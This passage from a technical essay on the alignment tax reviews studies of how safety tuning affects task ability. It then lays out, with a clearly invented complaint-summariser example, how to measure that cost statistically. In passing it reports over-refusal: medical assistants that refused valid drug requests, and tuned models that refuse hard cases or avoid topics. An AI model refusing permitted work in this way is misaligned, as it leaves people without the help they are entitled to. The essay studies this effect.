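Sun and colleagues' method changes the updates themselves. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise a loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. They compute gradients on small sets of general examples, turn them into perpendicular directions *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on, each of length 1, and subtract from the safety gradient *g* whatever lies along them:

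$$\tilde g=g-\sum_j\langle g,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

If a model has two parameters, a safety gradient of (3, 4) and a general direction of (1, 0), subtracting the part of the gradient along the general direction leaves an update of (0, 4). To a first approximation, this update doesn't change performance on the general examples. The subtraction also blocks changes that would have improved the general ability.

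With 200 examples for each direction, this method trained in 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in general data and 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT. It cut Llama's IFEval tax from 24.0 to 9.6 points after SFT and DPO. Part of the recovery came from reduced safety, since the score on one safety test fell from 59.4 to 45.8.

The method protects only the abilities covered by the chosen examples. When Sun and colleagues used only helpful conversations with DPO, accuracy on factual questions was only 1.94%, compared with 3.17% when they used examples about truthfulness. After SFT, the method recovered almost none of Qwen's 8-point loss on AdvGLUE. A developer with a single task is in a better position than the makers of a general assistant, because a few hundred examples could represent the whole task.

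Low-rank adapters, which the dialogue exercise used, did not prevent losses. Llama scored 16.8 on IFEval after SFT and DPO with adapters, compared with 43.3 after full-model tuning.

### The argument for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some safety methods make models more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots less toxic. It also made them so much more useful that every leading laboratory adopted it, including those with little interest in safety. The essay contrasts GPT-4 with its pretrained version, which is far harder to use. It also cites OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step and did much better on a test of resisting harmful requests.

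One reader objected that human raters reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. A model rewarded only for helpfulness would probably be at least as capable, so rewarding harmlessness may still reduce ability. The essay's authors replied that the gain in ability is integral to how the method works. Another reader added that a laboratory could spend the same money on improving ability directly, so the fair comparison is with the improvement that money would have bought.

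The first objection matters most for a task-specific model. Part of GPT-4's improvement over its pretrained version comes from learning to follow instructions, but a working summariser has already learned its job through SFT. The relevant test therefore adds or removes only the harmlessness data. Two studies made this comparison and got opposite results. Training on refusals lowered all four benchmark scores in Bekbayev and colleagues' study. Zahraei and colleagues' Llama model scored higher on capability benchmarks when its training included the safety examples. Neither study repeated its training runs.

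The example of o1 is also weak support, because better reasoning does not by itself make a model safer. In *Safety Tax*, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to between 29.5% and 60.4%.

Gains are possible, but a developer has no reason to expect one. Most task models would fall below the size threshold that Bai and colleagues reported, and so would lose performance, since many have a few billion parameters or fewer. Within that range, Sun and colleagues found that the loss did not shrink steadily as models grew. After SFT on safety data, Qwen2.5 lost 5.4 points on IFEval at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion.

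### Does a benchmark predict the loss on one task?

Sun and colleagues published enough scores for a rough test of whether a model's loss on one benchmark predicts its loss on another. They tuned each of their two chat models in 15 ways. Across the 15 versions, the correlation between the loss on MMLU, the set of exam questions, and the loss on IFEval is 0.88 for Llama and 0.89 for Qwen. Much of this correlation comes from one badly damaged version of each model. Without that version, the correlations fall to 0.64 and 0.57.

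The size of each version's loss is harder to predict than how the versions rank. One version of Llama lost 2.1 points on MMLU and 24.0 on IFEval, while another lost 4.4 on MMLU and 8.1 on IFEval. A developer who chose between them by MMLU would have picked the one that was much worse at following instructions. IFEval is itself a benchmark, and these versions share models and data, so the correlations may not hold for a real task.

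The InstructGPT results allow a comparison of general benchmarks with summarising and translation. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter model. The prompts for the first four tests contained no worked examples. In RTE, the model judges whether a passage supports a statement.

| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (answers from a passage) | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
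| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Summarising (ROUGE-L) | 22.5 | 22.7 | 22.0 |

PPO alone lowered the SQuADv2 score by 14 points and the translation score by 13, but the summarising score rose slightly. Adding pretraining text turned the SQuADv2 loss into a small gain, while the summarising score slipped. The SQuADv2 drop under PPO would therefore have correctly predicted the drop in translation but not the rise in summarising. RTE, which resembles the task of scoring factual consistency, rose under PPO while SQuADv2 fell.

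The summarising row is the weakest evidence in the table. Ouyang and colleagues give identical figures for news articles and Reddit posts, so one set is probably a copying error. ROUGE-L could also have stayed level while faithfulness changed.

Prompts from OpenAI's customers provide better evidence on faithfulness. On tasks such as summarising and answering from a given text, InstructGPT added information that was not in the source in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also scored lower than GPT-3 on two benchmarks, by 4.5 points on SQuADv2 and 12.3 on DROP. The model had become much better at using a text in one important respect, though the benchmarks alone would suggest it had become worse. The improvement is measured against GPT-3, so it includes the effect of SFT as well as that of the later tuning.

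Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT baseline's 73% of the time, but preferred the FLAN and T0 models' answers to the baseline's only 30% and 27% of the time. Training on benchmark-style tasks had not made the model more useful to these customers, because most of them wanted something else. In a sample of their prompts, 46% asked for open-ended writing and only 4% for summaries.

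Young offers a theoretical reason for such differences. Suppose that making a model safer moves its internal activity in one direction, and that improving at task *i* moves it in another. If *v* and *c<sub>i</sub>* are these directions, each with length 1, the tax rate for the task is

$$\tau_i=\langle v,c_i\rangle^2$$

This rate is the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 at 90 degrees, where safety can improve without affecting the task, and 0.25 at 60 degrees. The angle differs by task, so an average over other tasks may not be close to the rate for this one. Young also predicts that some of the overlap will shrink in larger models, which have more capacity to represent abilities separately, while the rest will remain.

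However, squaring removes the sign. Young reads a rate of 1 as an unavoidable loss, but under the same definitions it could mean that safety and the task always improve together. A developer would need the sign as well as the angle to predict a loss. Young presents the match with earlier experiments as an illustration, not proof. The theory also assumes that safety and each ability correspond to straight directions inside the model.

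Benchmarks and task tests also differ in ways that no theory of model internals would correct:

- **Inputs.** Exam questions and encyclopedia passages rarely contain threats, slurs or requests that resemble dangerous ones. The larger Tulu model lost faithfulness almost only on documents it disagreed with, and an ordinary benchmark contains few of those.
- **Baseline.** Published taxes rarely start from a model that has already been through task SFT. Such a model may have lost its skill at competition mathematics long before harmlessness tuning, and its users would not care.
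- **Prompt.** With worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 69.9 on SQuADv2 and GPT-3 scored 69.8, so the 4.5-point tax disappeared. Someone whose model runs without examples needs the figure without them.

A large benchmark loss is still a useful warning, because a model that has dropped 30 points on reasoning, as s1.1 did, may well have been damaged in other ways. A small loss is much weaker evidence that a model is undamaged. The medical assistants kept their exam scores but refused valid requests about drugs.

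The comparison with InstructGPT covers one family of models from 2022, tuned mainly to follow instructions, and its row for summaries is doubtful. A stronger test would apply the same harmlessness tuning to several task-specific models and compare how much each one's performance drops on its own task with how much it drops on a shared set of benchmarks.

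## How to design the measurement for one's own model

General benchmarks are a poor guide to how much harmlessness tuning reduces performance on one task, so a developer has to measure that directly. In an invented example, a small team at a delivery company has a model that summarises customer complaints for depot managers. The company receives 50,000 complaints a month, and about 4% contain threats, abuse, prejudice or other sensitive content. The model sometimes adds an insult the customer never wrote, or repeats a customer's prejudice as fact. The team has 1,000 training examples meant to stop this and wants to know how much tuning on them would reduce the quality of the summaries.

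They could work in six steps:

1. Write down how they will score the summaries, how they will treat refusals and how large a loss they will accept.
2. Train a harmlessness-tuned version and a neutral version, each with several random seeds.
3. Collect ordinary complaints and sensitive complaints as separate test groups.
4. Run every version on the same complaints and compare the summaries complaint by complaint.
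5. Have people check summaries from every version.
6. Repeat the test with weaker tuning, choose a strength and confirm the result on new complaints.

The task score is the share of a complaint's listed facts that the summary reports correctly, so a distorted fact counts as missing. A summary is harmful if it adds abusive or dangerous content that the complaint does not contain, or states a customer's prejudice as fact.

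### Three versions and several seeds

The developers compare the current task model with a tuned model, which has had harmlessness tuning, and a neutral model, which has had the same amount of extra training on neutral data.

The best neutral data match the harmlessness data in everything except the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which examines how training on bad examples changes a model's wider behaviour, pairs almost every harmful dataset with a control that has the same prompts, subject and format. For the summariser, the control would be the same 1,000 complaints with ordinary accurate summaries. Even training on a matched control can change a model. The model trained on the secure code control shifted by 0.275 on the paper's measure of misbehaviour, while no model trained on another control shifted by more than 0.090.

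A similar design can compare two kinds of tuning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two OpenAI models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and non-safety training data. One learned to refuse unsafe requests, and the other to give the safest useful answer.

The control summaries should also come from the same writer as the safe ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned a small Llama model on harmless general questions, once with answers from an outside source and once with the model's own answers. The model became much less safe with the outside answers than with its own. So if another model wrote the safe summaries for the complaints, it should write the neutral ones too.

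A random seed controls the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three identical training runs of a model that reasons in Greek. Confirming even the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version. The repeated runs also overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. The share of reasoning in Greek was the same in all three runs, so some measures need more seeds than others.

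The number of seeds also depends on what the developers want to know. The company will release one model, and the developers can compare it with the current one without training any others. They need several seeds to say that the harmlessness data caused the drop in task performance, or that the same tuning will cause a similar drop when they retrain next year.

### Ordinary and sensitive complaints

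A random sample of 1,240 complaints would contain only about 50 sensitive ones. The developers therefore collect 620 sensitive and 620 non-sensitive complaints. They write their definition of "sensitive" before they see any results and don't change it afterward. Some of the sensitive complaints can be matched pairs, like the two emails about a late driver. The table gives invented average task scores.

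| Complaints | Task model | Tuned model | Neutral model | Tax against task model | Tax against neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Sensitive | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.790 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Weighted by traffic | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.847 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The last row weights each group by its share of real traffic, so the tax against the task model is 0.96 × 0.002 + 0.04 × 0.100, or about 0.006. A simple average of the two groups would be 0.051, which would be accurate only for a company that receives as many abusive messages as ordinary complaints.

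As with the translated posts, the average hides most of the damage. About 2,000 sensitive complaints a month would have summaries that miss an extra tenth of the facts. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026), a guide to experiments on online services, advises against this kind of weighting when a change targets a small group of users, because that group then has very little effect on the result. It also recommends publishing both weighted and unweighted results and watching for changes in the size of each group. If sensitive complaints doubled to 8% at Christmas, the weighted tax would rise to 0.010 even though the model had not changed.

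### Comparing summaries of the same complaint

Some complaints are harder to summarise than others for every version. If the developers subtract one version's score from the other's on each complaint, much of that variation cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference as

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

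Suppose each version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.68. The variance of the difference is 0.0625 + 0.0625 − 2 × 0.68 × 0.0625, or 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.20. With 620 complaints, the standard error of the average difference is 0.20/√620, or 0.0080. If the developers ignored the pairing, they would calculate a standard error of 0.0142.

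The developers can estimate the uncertainty without a formula by using a bootstrap interval. They draw 620 complaints at random from the 620 in a group, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the average tax for this set, then repeat the process 10,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is a 95% interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many items, but it is convenient for the traffic-weighted tax. In that case, the developers redraw each group separately and then apply the weights.

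Both methods assume that the complaints are independent. If one customer sends five emails about the same parcel, the developers should draw or leave out all five together. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large after allowing for the shared passages. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual intervals, which rely on a normal curve, are also unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items. The 50 sensitive complaints in a random sample would have been too few for them.

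The summariser may also write a different summary of the same complaint each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of test items does. Averaging several summaries of each complaint reduces this noise. If the randomness accounts for 0.024 of the variance of 0.04, averaging four summaries per complaint from each version cuts that part to 0.006 and the total to 0.022. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature instead, because that changes the behaviour under test.

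The developers can test their method on a case where the true difference is zero by running the task model twice and treating the two sets of summaries as if they came from different versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this check. The developers can also delete the threat from some good summaries and confirm that the score falls.

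### Fixing the acceptable loss beforehand

A small test can easily miss a real loss, so in a non-inferiority test the developers start by assuming that the tuned model is unacceptably worse. They drop that assumption only if the data rule out a loss as large as a margin *m*.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets the margin before the data are seen, at the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. For ordinary complaints, the depot managers might accept a loss of 0.02. With about seven facts in each complaint, that is one extra missing fact in every seven summaries. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) discloses that its three-point margin was chosen after the data were seen. Two of its results had adjusted p-values of 0.051, just above the usual threshold, so a slightly different margin could have changed the conclusions.

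With a one-sided 5% test, the tuned model passes if

$$\bar d+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}<m$$

where *d̄* is the measured tax and SE is its standard error. A model whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing by luck.

The required number of complaints follows from this rule. If the tuning really costs nothing, the measured tax will still differ from zero by chance, but it will be below 0.842 standard errors in 80% of experiments. For the model to pass in 80% of experiments, the margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.487, standard errors. The standard error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, so

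$$n=\left(\frac{2.487\,s}{m}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.487\times0.20}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 620$$

Halving the margin to 0.01 raises the required number to about 2,470 complaints. A true loss of 0.01 with the original margin has the same effect, because the true loss is then only 0.01 below the limit. With the original margin and no true loss, using a separate set of complaints for each version would require about 1,930 complaints per set. If both versions summarize the same complaints, with four summaries of each complaint as in the example above, 340 complaints would be enough.

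Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses the same formula to plan equivalence tests, which require the difference to be within the margin in both directions. The formula gives too small a sample for these tests. When the true difference is zero, a test of that size has only a 60% chance of passing, and an 80% chance would take about 860 complaints here. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had a margin stated in advance.

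The sensitive complaints vary more. If *s* is 0.30, a margin of 0.02 would take about 1,390 of them, so the developers settle for 0.05 and test separately for missed threats. The results are then:

| Complaints | Measured tax | Upper limit | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Pass |
| Sensitive | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.05 | Fail |
| Weighted by traffic | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.02 | Pass |

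A company that looked only at the weighted score would have released this model.

These calculations apply to one tuned model. To compare the tuned and neutral versions in general, the developers have to include the variation between seeds:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{2v^2}{k}$$

Here *v* is the standard deviation between seeds and *k* is the number of seeds for each version. If *v* is 0.01, three seeds per version give a standard error of 0.0082 before any variation between complaints is included. The total standard error must be at most 0.0080, so no number of complaints would be enough. With five seeds per version, about 1,620 complaints would be enough.

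### McNemar's test for missed threats

McNemar's test compares two versions of a model on an outcome that is either right or wrong, such as whether a summary reports a threat or insult correctly. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to detect damage from methods that make models cheaper to run. Here are invented results for the 620 sensitive complaints.

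| | Tuned model correct | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Task model correct** | 430 | 70 |
| **Task model wrong** | 35 | 85 |

The task model is correct on 500 complaints and the tuned model on 465. The 515 complaints on which both succeed or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. That leaves 105 disagreements, known as discordant pairs. With *b* = 70 and *c* = 35, McNemar's statistic is

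$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{35^2}{105}\approx 11.7$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact, one-sided version of the test. If the two model versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 70 or more heads in 105 tosses is less than one in a thousand.

The test shows that the tuned model is worse, but not by how much. The loss is 35/620, or 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6. If the same 70 and 35 disagreements had come from 6,200 complaints, the statistic would still be 11.7, but the loss would be only 0.56 points. The tuned model would then be statistically significantly worse, but its loss would be well within a two-point margin.

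The 35 improvements cancel out half of the 70 new failures in the overall score. Singh found the same kind of cancellation in 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, where the share of items whose result changed was typically about five times the change in accuracy. The developers should read all 70 failures to see whether the tuned model omits threats, softens them or attributes them to the wrong person.

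### What to do with refusals

Excluding refusals from the average can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose a task model averages 0.80 on 100 sensitive complaints, scoring 0.875 on 80 easier ones and 0.50 on 20 harder ones. If tuning makes the model refuse the 20 harder ones and changes nothing else, its average rises to 0.875 when refusals are excluded and falls to 0.70 when they count as zero.

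| Treatment of refusals | Task model | Tuned model | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the tuned model's average | 0.800 | 0.875 | −0.075 |
| Leave those complaints out for both models | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.000 |
| Score them as zero | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.100 |

Only the last row includes the harm to managers who receive no summary. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical exam questions, likewise counts refusals and missing answers as wrong. *RefusalBench* (2025) gives credit on an answerable question only if the model answers it well. The scoring software may need changing to count refusals as failures. *Eywa* (2026) reports that a standard scorer for questions about long conversations could give a model credit for refusing a question it should have answered.

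Scoring models only on the items they all answered sometimes makes little difference. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, doing so changed none of the 17 models' scores by more than 1.3 points. Excluding items is riskier with harmlessness tuning, which is likely to cause refusals on the complaints that matter most.

Scoring a visible refusal as zero ranks it below a summary that reverses a threat, which may still score 0.71. The developers should therefore publish the refusal rate and the score on answered complaints alongside the overall average.

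LLM judges can also refuse. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to grade a quarter of the items in a test of relevance, while another graded them all. If a judge declines to grade 5% of the summaries and gives the rest an average of 0.70, the average over all the summaries could be from 0.665 to 0.715, depending on the missing scores. That range is as wide as the margin for sensitive complaints, so people should grade the summaries the judge declines.

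### Dividing the budget between scorers and readers

Readers need to check some of the summaries that a program has scored. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how many. Their method scores every item automatically, sends a random share *p* to readers and uses the readers' results to correct the average. The best share is

$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}\cdot\frac{e}{V-e}}$$

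where *c<sub>s</sub>* is the cost of an automatic score, *c<sub>r</sub>* is the cost of a reader's score, *V* is the variance of the readers' scores and *e* is the scorer's mean squared error. If *e* is close to *V* or larger, the scorer is no help and readers should score everything.

The developers measure a tax by applying the formula to the difference between the two versions' scores. For ordinary complaints, *V* is 0.04. Suppose it costs $2 to read both summaries of a complaint and $0.02 to score both automatically, and the budget is $1,240.

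| Scorer's error, *e* | Share read | Complaints scored | Complaints read | Standard error of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 100% | 0 | 620 | 0.0080 |
| 0.03 | 17% | 3,384 | 586 | 0.0074 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 9,153 | 528 | 0.0047 |

The weaker scorer barely helps. With the better one, the same budget is worth about 1,800 readings. In both cases, nearly all the money goes to readers. The developers have to estimate *e* from the differences between the versions, not from scores of single summaries.

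In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend a simpler method that needs no correction. The developers sort the complaints into bands by automatic score, send the same proportion of each band to readers and weight the bands by size. In tests on three sets of human preferences, omitting the bands raised the squared error by 7% to 62% for the same number of human labels. With ten bands, adding the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

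Sending readers more items from the bands where the scorer's output seemed uncertain halved the squared error for one question-answering system. It raised the error by 72% for another, because the scorer gave confident scores to answers on which the human results varied. A small team is safer taking equal proportions from each band. It should also use few bands, since with only 100 labels, five bands worked better than ten in one of the datasets.

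All of this suits ordinary complaints, which are plentiful. Sensitive complaints are scarce and more likely to confuse the scorer, so people should read all 620. They also need to read summaries from every version, since a scorer's error rates can change with tuning. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a correction learned from one model worked for three others but was wrong by 0.31 for a model told to be unhelpful.

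### Measuring the benefit as carefully as the cost

The reduction in harm is also a difference between two uncertain scores. Suppose 12% of the task model's summaries of sensitive complaints are harmful, compared with 10% of the neutral model's and 3% of the tuned model's. Of the nine-point improvement, seven points then come from the harmlessness data and two from further training of any kind. To test this difference, the developers need the same pairing, intervals and seeds, and a harm scorer that they did not use as a reward during training.

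The scorer can be badly wrong about a model tuned for a narrow task. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study from Canada's National Research Council, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four Llama and Qwen models on tasks such as school mathematics, multiple-choice science and true-or-false questions. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to score the answers.

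Models tuned to reply with one letter or word often did the same with the unsafe prompts. When asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, one model replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked this as unsafe. After tuning on the science questions, the share of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers marked unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Many of these answers were single characters that could not have helped anyone do harm.

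This mistake could also exaggerate the benefit of a safety method. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the parameter changes from fine-tuning to preserve a model's earlier safety training. SafeLoRA lowered the same Qwen model's rate to 4.5%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model was again producing readable answers, which the classifier could judge properly.

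The conclusions also changed with the benchmark and the evaluator. After tuning on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model appeared safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. As training went on, Llama Guard often flagged fewer of the smallest Llama model's answers as harmful, while a second evaluator classified more of them as complying with the request. Both results could be correct, because a model can comply with a request without writing anything dangerous.

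Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the outputs, which is high when text is incoherent, alongside any safety score. They also suggest rewriting safety tests to fit the model's task. For the company, this means asking the model to summarise abusive complaints instead of asking it how to commit crimes. People should read samples of both the summaries that the classifier marks as harmful and those it passes.

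The tests also have to be hard enough to reveal harm. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) examined how defences against one risk, such as toxic output, affected others, such as bias and leaks of private data. They found significant side effects in 77% of 166 tests, most of them harmful. Some appeared only when the researchers used stronger methods of extracting private data than asking for it directly. For four of the harmful cases, they gave the model an equal amount of neutral training, which did not reproduce the damage. The company should check whether a summariser tuned against abuse reveals customers' addresses or medical details more often than it did before tuning.

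### Choosing a tuning strength

A single tuned model shows only one possible trade-off between task quality and safety. The developers can find others by tuning more models with different numbers of safe examples, using neutral examples to keep each total at 1,000. The table gives invented results for the sensitive complaints.

| Safe examples | Harmful summaries | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral model) | 10% | 0.79 |
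| 100 | 6% | 0.79 |
| 300 | 4% | 0.78 |
| 600 | 3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.70 |

These points form a curve when plotted with harm on one axis and task score on the other. Going from 600 to 1,000 safe examples lowers the task score without reducing harm further, so 600 is the better choice. Going from 300 to 600 lowers the task score by three points and produces about six fewer harmful summaries out of 620, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 300 examples, the tax against the task model is 0.02 and its upper limit is 0.04, within the margin of 0.05.

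Real curves can flatten in the same way. *BSO* (2026) varied the strength of a safety penalty from 5 to 50 in a small Qwen model. Harmlessness improved up to about 30, but beyond that the model avoided more topics without becoming less harmful.

SafeLoRA shows how much the choice of version matters. For the larger Llama model tuned on mathematics, the version with the fewest harmful answers reduced the harmful-answer rate from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another version from the same experiment reduced the rate to 3.2% and kept accuracy at 67.8%. A developer who chose a version by harm alone would have lost 18 points of accuracy to lower the harmful-answer rate by less than one more point.

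Curves also allow a fair comparison between methods. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models trained in many different ways mostly fell along a single line, with safer models being less helpful. Even training for both at once produced another point on that line. A new method that seems to preserve more quality may therefore just tune the model less. The developers should compare methods at the same level of harm and prefer a new one only if it has a higher task score at that level.

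The version that looks best out of five probably does so partly by chance. Before release, the developers should test it once more, using the same margins, on sensitive and ordinary complaints that they did not use to choose it.
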